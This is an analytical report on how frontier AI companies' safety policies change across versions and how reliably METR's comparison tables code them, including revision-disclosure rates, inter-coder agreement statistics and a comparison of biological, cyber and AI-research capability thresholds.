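| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (3 February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (7 April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (8 February 2025) | February 2026 version |
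| Naver | AI Safety Framework (17 June 2024) | Version 2.0 (7 July 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 June 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Same |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, NVIDIA | First versions (all February 2025) | Same |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy (2 July 2024) | Same |

METR gives version numbers only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For the other nine companies, the middle column shows the version that was current when METR coded the policies.

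The dates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind match the companies' own version lists. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as its newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still used a type of threshold introduced in that version. The dates for the other ten companies come from Zhu's September 2026 study, so they would not reflect anything published later.

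The six companies with newer policies account for 47 of METR's 89 marks, so more than half of the marks describe policies that the companies have replaced. xAI's marks went out of date almost at once, because it published a new policy on 30 December 2025, the same month as METR's table. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. METR includes all five in its index of company policies but has not recoded its table to match.

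### What changes from one version to the next

Zhu measured how much the policies change when companies revise them. The study covers 43 files from the twelve companies, including some that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. From these versions, Zhu chose twelve consecutive pairs and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether in firm words such as "must" or weak ones such as "may".

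A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its strength did not count.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In the rest, the company strengthened it.

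The 75% figure partly reflects a coding rule. If a revision made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The figure also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48% of all material changes when these additions are included. This count weights every commitment equally, but a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to pause.

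Revisions also differed widely. OpenAI weakened or removed 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed in moving to version 2, while Google DeepMind weakened or removed only six of the 16 it materially changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1.

### How much companies disclose

Most companies publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. An analyst could save a great deal of work by using these accounts to decide which marks to check again, but Zhu's results suggest that the analyst would miss many marks that need checking.

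For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. The answer can be unclear. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its policy every six months, but its February 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve. Microsoft described the change in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn from this that the schedule changed, but not that Microsoft had doubled the maximum interval.

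On Zhu's *strict reading*, the account must make clear that the commitment changed and in which direction, although it may do this for a whole group of commitments at once. The Microsoft change is unidentified on this reading. On the *lenient reading*, the account only has to name the commitment or the specific group it belongs to, so the Microsoft change counts as identified.

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. These eight contain 392 material changes, including additions. The accounts do not identify 252 of them (64%) on the strict reading, or 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The difference is 134 changes where, as in Microsoft's case, the company mentioned the subject without saying what it had done. The exact rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text and on how coders distinguished a full account from a partial one.

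xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of these rates. They contain another 88 material changes. Treating all 88 as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Companies also reported weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, their accounts did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the relevant subject about equally often for both kinds of change, but were more likely to omit the direction of the change when they had weakened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide the weakening.

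California's SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text within 30 days and justify the change, but not to list every commitment affected. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

A *redline*, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, avoids much of this problem. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic publishes redlines. According to its version list, it has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

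### Why the marks stay the same

A mark of "present" changes to "absent" only when a policy no longer contains any passage that fits the category. Most revisions leave such a passage in place. In the eight revisions with an account, companies weakened 148 commitments but kept them in the policy, removed 31, and moved eight elsewhere. A coder would still find the 148 weakened passages. Even where a company removed a passage, another might be enough for the same mark.

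Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy with version 2.0 in October 2024, between METR's first edition in August and its second in November. Zhu counts 79 material changes in that revision, 47 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

Anthropic's commitment on pausing changed between versions of its policy. In version 1.0, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In version 2.0, the corresponding passage instead committed it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which could mean using temporary measures that gave the same assurance. METR's November edition still listed conditions for halting among the themes that Anthropic's policy shared with the other policies.

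Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 made smaller edits with a similar result. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold for speeding up AI research if it led to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The edit removed the rough multiple and the comparison period that outsiders could have used, though Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the revision.

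In the same revision, the company replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which made it harder to tell who was responsible for a decision. METR marked both capability thresholds and accountability as present in the new version. Both marks fit METR's definitions, because the policy still contains a threshold and provides for internal oversight.

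Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, does not restore the lost details. Its research threshold still refers to "historical rates". The company added a section on governance, but it describes legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming the bodies that conduct them.

Presence coding can miss improvements too. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the security it recommends for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The new level is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not backed by a state. The company also added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to cover harm that would be significant but not severe. METR had already marked model weight security and capability thresholds as present in the company's policy, so neither improvement would show in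 the table.

In the same revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, Google DeepMind also dropped the higher of its two illustrative levels for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That level was for models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs. METR quotes both levels from version 3.0. Google DeepMind kept a close equivalent of the lower level in version 3.1 and attached regular risk assessments to it. In its changelog, the company does not mention the removal and says only that it merged misalignment with AI research and set out how it would handle the remaining level.

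### Recoding Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 is a harder test for METR's table, because Anthropic calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite". Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 added one. Anthropic's account of the revision is more than 14,000 words long but does not identify 58 of these changes on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one.

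Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to introduce specified safeguards when a capability threshold was crossed. Version 3.0 separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced regular Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for the company's safety work.

The table shows how these changes would affect METR's nine marks for Anthropic, all of which were "present" in December 2025.

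| Element | What changed in version 3.0 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic kept thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons | Still present |
| Model weight security | It moved its commitments on security audits to another document | Probably still present |
| Deployment mitigations | It separated its own commitments from industry recommendations | Probably still present |
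| Halting deployment | It limited its promise to delay to cases where it is clearly ahead of competitors | Disputed; absent on a strict reading |
| Halting development | It replaced a promise to pause training with the same limited promise | Disputed; absent on a strict reading |
| Capability elicitation | It replaced the assessments that its earlier promise applied to | Uncertain; needs a new supporting passage |
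| Evaluation frequency | It replaced the old triggers for testing with Risk Reports every three to six months | Still present |
| Accountability | It set rules for external review of Risk Reports | Still present |
| Updating | It continued to provide for revisions and a changelog | Still present |

The marks for halting are the most likely to change. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities reached a level that required stronger security than the company had in place. In version 3.0, the promise applies only if Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. In that case, Anthropic says it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes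 it has a significant lead.

METR's definitions of the two halting elements do not mention competitors. A strict coder could therefore remove both marks, since Anthropic could reach a dangerous capability without being clearly ahead and would then have no duty to delay under this passage. METR would probably keep them, judging by its past decisions, such as accepting a much vaguer passage from NVIDIA. The strict reading fits METR's definition better, but METR has published no rule that settles the matter.

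In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it to. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment that a coder could count.

The marks for model weight security and deployment mitigations depend on which passages a coder counts. METR looks for protections the company will put in place, so advice to the industry should not count. Anthropic kept some commitments of its own, which it described as "difficult but still achievable", so both marks would probably stay the same.

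Anthropic's rules on evaluation frequency no longer include its earlier triggers for a full assessment, such as the fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and provides for extra updates on the risks of individual models between them. This schedule is still a concrete timeline, so the policy would keep its mark if the coder accepts Risk Reports as evaluations.

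The change is clearer for a coder who records which threats each policy covers. METR's separate table of threat models lists cyberattacks for Anthropic because, in version 2.2, Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that needed more investigation, and cyberattacks were the only entry. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0 and did not mention the removal in its account of the revision. A coder using version 3.0 would therefore have to delete cyberattacks from Anthropic's entry in the threat-model table but would keep the mark for capability thresholds. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks.

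Later versions have continued to change in ways the nine marks cannot show. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve external reviewers of Risk Reports. In version 3.4, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance have access to the unredacted reports and instead required access for at least 200 employees. The first change strengthens oversight and the second probably weakens it, but accountability would be marked "present" throughout.

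### Different texts with the same version label

The same version number can refer to more than one text. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same label without assigning a new version number.

Most of the edits were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired broken text. Magic updated the scores it used to explain its 50% threshold on a coding test, but did not change the threshold itself. Two days after publishing its August 2025 policy, xAI deleted "AISI" from a list of organisations involved in choosing topics for its biological-weapons filter.

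Meta's replacement was more serious. Its Frontier AI Framework was still labelled "version 1.1" in late March 2025, but it no longer covered the same models. The original policy covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models. Meta deleted "match or", which excluded models that only equalled them. One condition for withholding a model had also referred to the model's contribution to "a catastrophic outcome". Meta changed this to "a threat scenario", its term for a way such an outcome could come about.

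Zhu classifies both changes as material. The study's main text calls two of the nine replacements material, but the appendix shows that both material changes were in Meta's file and none were in the other eight.

Two analysts could both correctly report reading version 1.1 of Meta's policy and still disagree about which models it covered. METR lists Meta's policy without a version number or date, so readers cannot tell from the list which file METR used.

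### Recording the version and coding again

Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score the policy again when the company revises it. They should also record the date they downloaded each document and keep a copy, because some files have been replaced and companies do not always leave old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders can read its descriptions of the changes but cannot check them.

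Recoding every policy after every revision would take a lot of work, especially for a company that issues five versions in five months. Redlines make this much easier because an analyst can check the marked edits instead of comparing the full texts. Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found five material changes among 61 commitments. All five appear in the redline, which contains only 15 marked edits. Anthropic's written summaries don't identify two of them on the strict reading.

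METR quotes the passages behind its marks, which saves some of the work of recoding a new version. An analyst can search the new version for each quotation and recode the element if the passage has changed or disappeared. Naver, for example, received its mark for evaluation frequency because it planned quarterly tests. It dropped that passage in July 2026 and now provides for assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. The mark may still be justified, because METR accepts testing "before deployment" as a timeline, but it needs a new supporting quotation.

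## Would another coder mark the same text the same way?

Marks can change even when a policy does not. METR published its table in March 2025 and again in December, with the same twelve companies and nine elements. Of the 108 marks, 101 are the same in both editions. The other seven are:

| Company and element | March | December | Passage behind the "present" mark | New policy in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
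| Cohere, deployment mitigations | Absent | Present | Blocklists, classifiers and human review to catch unsafe outputs | No |
| NVIDIA, halting development | Absent | Present | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | No |
| NVIDIA, accountability | Absent | Present | Teams with authority to intervene in development and launches | No |
| Meta, evaluation frequency | Absent | Present | Tests on an early version of a model, then more if needed | No |
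| xAI, halting deployment | Absent | Present | Limits on how often a model answers restricted questions or lies | Yes |
| xAI, accountability | Absent | Present | Named risk owners and possible steps in an emergency | Yes |
| xAI, evaluation frequency | Present | Absent | An intention to test models before public deployment | Yes |

According to Zhu, Cohere and NVIDIA have each published only one version of their policies, and neither has replaced a file without changing its label. METR therefore coded the same text twice and reached different results on three marks. Meta's mark is probably a fourth case. Meta replaced its file in early 2025, but none of the differences Zhu lists concerns the timing of tests. xAI replaced its February draft with a new policy in August, so its three marks may reflect a change in the policy, the coding, or both.

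The total rose from 84 to 89 mostly because of recoding. xAI gained two marks and lost one, for a net gain of one. The other four came from companies that had not changed the relevant text. The higher total is therefore little evidence that companies improved their policies during 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published new versions in the same period and kept every mark.

Row totals can also hide changes. Nine companies have the mark for evaluation frequency in each edition, but Meta replaced xAI in the later one.

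METR does not explain the new marks. It may have missed the passages in March, or read them and decided they did not count. For Cohere, it had already quoted pages on either side of the passage it added in December. A more careful search would fix an oversight, but a disagreement about what counts needs a clearer rule.

Coders have no such rule for marking Cohere's deployment mitigations. METR defines these as measures against unauthorised use of a model's "dangerous capabilities". Cohere's filters catch "unsafe outputs", and its policy mainly addresses harms such as malware and discrimination. A coder who thinks "dangerous" means catastrophic would mark the element absent, as METR did in March, while one who includes everyday harms would mark it present.

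### What counts as a condition for halting?

The two halting elements are the hardest to code consistently. To meet METR's definitions fully, a passage has to commit the developer to stopping, name a dangerous capability as the trigger, and connect the stop to missing protections.

NVIDIA's passage mentions only the pause itself. The full sentence describes "early detection of potential risks" and mechanisms for pausing, but it does not promise that NVIDIA will use those mechanisms. A lenient coder could still count the passage, reasoning that a company would hardly build such mechanisms without intending to use them. METR's two editions code the passage differently.

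xAI's mark for halting deployment raises a different problem. In its August 2025 policy, xAI sets two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. Besides the 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions, the model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. Neither criterion is worded as a promise to stop. A coder has to infer that xAI will hold back a model that fails.

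That inference is reasonable, and the numbers make xAI's criteria easier to check than most companies' promises. But METR's definition requires a dangerous capability, and lying is a tendency rather than a capability as METR uses the word elsewhere. The limit is also loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

The same passage makes xAI's missing mark for evaluation frequency look odd. xAI has to test a model before deploying it to know that it meets the deployment criteria. In March, METR accepted testing "before public deployment" as a timeline because xAI's draft mentioned it explicitly. In December, METR apparently did not accept an inferred timeline, although it accepted an inferred promise to halt.

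A stricter coder might count only firm promises to withhold or withdraw a dangerous model when protections fall short. The table applies that rule to the nine companies whose policies METR marks as covering halts to deployment.

| Company | What the policy provides | Meets the stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Will not deploy until it has added appropriate safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic | Will withdraw a model if temporary measures cannot reduce the risk enough | Yes |
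| Google DeepMind | Deploys externally only after approving the argument that a model is safe | Yes |
| Meta | Will not release a model that remains at its "high" risk level | Yes |
| Microsoft | Will pause deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Yes |
| OpenAI | Does not deploy highly capable models until it has sufficiently minimised the risks | Yes |
| G42 | Must "restrict" deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection | Doubtful |
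| Naver | "Should only" deploy if safeguards have proven effective | Doubtful |
| xAI | Sets limits on answers to restricted questions and on dishonesty | Doubtful |

The count for halting deployment could therefore range from six to nine. For halting development, the stricter rule would remove NVIDIA and probably Google DeepMind, whose quoted passage contains no promise to pause. That count could range from six to eight.

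The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from other chapters of METR's report. Under halting deployment, METR quotes a passage of OpenAI's policy that lets an internal advisory group recommend more safeguards and lets the company's leadership accept "any residual risks". A coder who checked only that passage might remove the mark, because the firm promise appears in the chapter on capability thresholds. A second coder can disagree with a mark because the quoted evidence is weak, even though the policy contains better evidence.

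### Does xAI have capability thresholds?

METR and Stelling et al. appear to disagree about whether xAI's August 2025 policy contains capability thresholds. METR marks them as present, but Stelling et al. write in a footnote that xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds "but the final version removed them".

The draft gave example limits for three tests in a table. Two were capability limits, set at 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 30% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The third was a 50% limit on lying in MASK. By August, xAI had adopted the limit on lying and the 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions. According to Stelling and colleagues, the capability limits had been removed.

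METR's mark did not depend on those limits. In December, METR mainly quoted an introductory sentence about the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that xAI "may utilize". In March, it had quoted a nearly identical sentence from the draft to support the same mark. METR evidently accepts a policy that uses numerical limits to manage severe risks, whether or not the numbers measure ability.

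Stelling and colleagues seem to require a limit on what a model is able to do. They use separate indicators for risk and for protections, and the share of questions a model answers belongs with the protections. xAI's test uses that share, so a model with expert knowledge of viruses could pass by refusing nearly every question, and one that knew little could fail by answering them badly.

METR's written definition supports Stelling and colleagues on this point, because it refers to thresholds at which "specific AI capabilities" would pose severe risk. If xAI's mark were removed, the count for capability thresholds would fall from nine companies to eight. But xAI's draft was not very specific. It gave its limits as "X%" with an example in brackets, and xAI said it would set the real ones in a later version, so a strict coder might not have given the draft a mark either.

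The disagreement has practical consequences. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's example limit for cyberattacks. The next month, xAI published a policy without that limit. METR's table has the same mark for xAI's capability thresholds before and after that change.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a codebook by having two people apply it to the same text independently. The simplest measure is the share of decisions they agree on, but this can be misleading. If almost every policy contains an element, two coders who mark "present" without reading anything will agree almost every time.

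*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

METR's marks for Cohere and NVIDIA can serve as an example if we treat the March and December editions as two coders. Each edition contains 18 marks, one per company for each of the nine elements.

1. The editions differ on three of the 18 marks. Observed disagreement is 3 ÷ 18, or about 0.17.
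2. Together they contain 36 marks, of which 15 are "present" and 21 "absent". If someone drew two of the 36 at random, the chance of getting one of each would be (2 × 15 × 21) ÷ (36 × 35), or 0.5. This is the expected disagreement.
3. Alpha is 1 − (0.17 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.67.

The editions agree on 83% of the marks, which suggests much more reliable coding than the reliability coefficient of 0.67 does. METR's coding of these two companies only just meets Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, which Zhu gives as 0.667.

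Eighteen marks are too few for a reliable estimate. With one fewer change, alpha would be just under 0.8. Adding the other six companies that did not publish a new version between the editions gives 72 marks, four changes and an alpha of 0.85. That alpha is good, but it measures how consistent METR was with itself. Independent coders might well agree less, since METR presumably had its March table to work from.

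### Language models as coders

Zhu's study of policy revisions includes formal reliability checks, though language models did all the independent coding. A Claude model made the first pass through the 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. For each one, the coder decided whether the change was material, whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, and whether the company had announced it fully, partly or not at all.

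Zhu then ran the same model three more times on all 710 commitments and gave a sample of 50 to two other Claude models. The table shows alpha for each decision.

| Coders compared | Material change? | Direction of change | How announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs, with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Three repeat runs, with the final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
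| Claude Opus 5.5, with the final codes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the final codes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with each other | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The last column covers only material changes for which the company had published an account. This left 33 cases for the two other models, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 0.30 to 0.82.

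The models reliably identified whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but they were less reliable at distinguishing full announcements from partial ones. A typical example is Microsoft's note about "adjusting the update cadence", which gave no direction. Zhu first accepted it as a full announcement, then changed it to partial after all three repeat runs disagreed.

Decisions like this had a large effect on one of the main results. After the repeat runs, Zhu re-read 249 disputed commitments, had new copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier codes, and settled the remaining disagreements. The policies and the companies' accounts stayed the same, but the share of changes that companies had failed to announce fell from 53% to 30% on the lenient reading, where a partial announcement is enough. On the strict reading, it fell only from 67% to 64%.

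The blind recoding also shows why raw agreement can mislead. The new copies agreed with Zhu on 93% of decisions about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43. Nearly all the disputed changes were material, so high agreement was likely even by chance.

More model runs would not remove the limits of these checks. The repeat runs agree with the final codes partly because Zhu revised the codes in response to them. All the models belong to one family and may make the same mistakes. On announcements, they agreed with each other more than with the final codes, which suggests that consistent models can differ from the person who wrote the rules. Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled every dispute. Zhu acknowledges that no other person coded the text independently.

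Anthropic also makes the models that coded its own policy, but the results show no obvious bias in its favour. In the final codes, 88% of the material changes to Anthropic's existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 67% for the other companies. A smaller bias is still possible, and coding the policies with another model family would be a better check.

### How the unit of text changes the result

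Coders can agree on every passage and still produce different totals if they divide the text differently. Zhu counted each commitment separately, which gave 392 changes, 64% of them unannounced by the strict measure. Grouping the same changes by policy section gives 170 units, and the unannounced share drops to 49%.

The unannounced share drops when counted by section because Zhu counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. If a company announces one of five changes in a section, 80% of the changes are unannounced when counted by commitment, but the whole section counts as announced. When Zhu instead counted a section as unannounced if more than half of its changes were unannounced, the share was 58%.

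Which figure to use depends on the question. The share by commitment is more useful for following a particular promise, such as a pause, while the share by section better describes how well a company's account directs readers to the parts of the policy that changed.

METR uses a still larger unit, the whole policy, which gets one mark per element if at least one passage supports it. Anthropic's mark for halting development rests on a passage in which the company promises to pause training and explains how it will monitor for the trigger. NVIDIA earns the same mark with part of one sentence. Counting separate commitments would distinguish the two, but it would also reward companies for splitting one promise into several sentences.

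### What METR and SaferAI disclose

METR does not say how many people coded the policies, whether anyone checked their decisions, or how often they disagreed. The December introduction mentions updated policies and new legal texts, but not that METR had changed its marks for policies that stayed the same. Readers can find those changes only by comparing the two tables.

Stelling and colleagues disclose more about how they scored the policies. One researcher scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored governance. Two other researchers then reviewed every score for consistency, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained.

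This process probably caught many errors, but it does not measure reliability. The reviewers were checking existing scores, which may have influenced them, and the team reports its final consensus but no measure of how much its members disagreed at first. The scale also requires fine judgements, since a policy earns 25% for "partially" addressing a criterion and 50% for "moderately" addressing it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

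Adding a second coder would take fairly little work for a table the size of METR's, which has only 108 marks. The two coders could work independently, publish alpha for the whole table, and list the passages on which they disagreed. Language models could help find the difficult cases, as they did for Zhu, with a person making the final decision. Where the disagreement comes from the definition itself, METR could report a range, such as six to nine companies for halting deployment.

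## What does a shared capability threshold amount to?

METR marks capability thresholds as present in nine of the twelve policies. A policy gets the mark if it sets a threshold for at least one severe risk, so a policy with a threshold for biological weapons alone looks the same in the table as a policy with thresholds for several dangers. METR also quotes the thresholds for each risk, which lets a reader code each risk separately.

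### From nine companies to five

The risks METR found most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research is a concern because it could make AI advance faster than developers can add protections. The table shows which of the nine companies have a threshold for each risk, based on the passages METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
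|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, G42 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 6 |

All nine companies have a biological or chemical threshold, eight have thresholds for at least two of the three risks, and only five have thresholds for all three. A coder using the same quotations could therefore count 75%, 67% or 42% of the twelve policies, depending on how many of these risks the coder requires.

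The gaps have different explanations. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic deferred its decision on cyberattacks, partly because stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary if defenders could use the same abilities. xAI relied on its models' refusals, citing outside tests in which the models were worse at hacking than a human professional. Meta treated automated AI research as something that could worsen other dangers, and considered it when testing for them.

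Some of the thresholds are debatable too. xAI's biological threshold is its limit on answers to restricted questions, and Stelling and colleagues apparently would not count such a limit. Magic called its levels "illustrative" and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model. Without these two, seven companies would have a biological threshold and only four would have all three thresholds.

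METR's second table, which lists the risks that each policy covers, gives higher numbers for two of the three risks:

| Risk | Policies that cover it | Policies with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |

The ten policies that METR counts as covering cyberattacks include Anthropic's, in which the company promised only to study them. METR left cyberattacks out of Anthropic's entry in March 2025 and added them in December.

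Companies with thresholds for the same risk can set them at very different levels. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set its lower threshold for AI research at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Amazon's only threshold for AI research is the ability to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. A model could pass the first two thresholds well before it reached Amazon's.

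Anthropic has since raised its own threshold. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles.

### Five biological thresholds compared

The nine companies agree most on the risk from biological and chemical weapons, so their wording on it is a good test of what that agreement means. The next table compares five companies' main thresholds for known weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, and OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other three entries use text METR quoted in December 2025, though Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since revised their policies.

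| Company and level | Who gets help | Compared with what | What the model must do | Amount of help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Help them make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | "Significantly" |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Help them create a known threat | "Meaningful" |
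| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Add to the expected harm | "Severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a science education | Not stated | Help them develop and deliver a known threat | "Meaningful" |
| Amazon, critical | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research or tools | Enable them to produce and use a weapon reliably | "Material" |

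The companies use different labels for similar people. Someone with a science degree has a "basic" background in Anthropic's policy and is "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's. If the degree is in a relevant subject, the same person is a "novice" in OpenAI's. Microsoft's Critical level includes models that make known weapons much easier for low-skilled people to develop and deliver. A model that gives low-skilled people this much help could therefore be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI, which reserves Critical for novel threats and for models that can complete the work without human intervention.

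Google DeepMind describes the attackers' resources rather than their skill. A virologist working alone with little money has few resources but is not a novice, so help that only such a person could use might count towards Google DeepMind's threshold without meeting OpenAI's High level, which covers help to novices.

The difference between the baselines will matter more over time. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Amazon compares its model with whatever research and tools are publicly available, and gives no date. If those tools include other companies' AI models, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to reach each time a competitor releases a better model. A model that offered the same help as a competitor's free model could then be well above OpenAI's threshold but below Amazon's.

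Anthropic's earlier threshold, as METR quoted it in March 2025, compared full access to the model with "2023-level online resources". It applied to attackers who had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise to begin with. The current threshold for known weapons gives no baseline or time limit.

None of the five companies puts a number on how much help is too much, so two experts could agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether its help is "meaningful". Numbers are more common for other risks. Magic's cyber threshold, for example, includes at least a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs of searching for unknown vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure.

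### Changing a threshold without changing the mark

Anthropic's higher biological threshold has changed more than its lower one. In version 2.2, the higher threshold covered help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. By version 3.2, it covered significant help for teams, such as those with expert support, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help if the threshold's wording was taken literally, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) notes. Anthropic did not accept that reading because it did not match the danger the company had in mind, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

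Under the new wording, the model must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the small number of leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. Anthropic adds that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

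The new threshold requires a more capable model, because significant help is no longer enough, but it requires less severe harm, because damage comparable to COVID-19 now counts. It is also clearer than the old one. A table with a single mark shows none of these changes.

Companies also have to decide how certain they must be that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that the model belonged there. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains that it has treated thresholds as crossed when it could not rule this out, and its decisions involve "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A vague threshold with a cautious decision rule may trigger protections sooner than a precise one that requires proof.

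### Ability or expected harm?

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into common units. They began by classifying the cyber thresholds:

| Company and level | Type of threshold | Does it specify a comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Outcome: additional expected harm | Yes |
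| OpenAI, High | Ability | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability | No |

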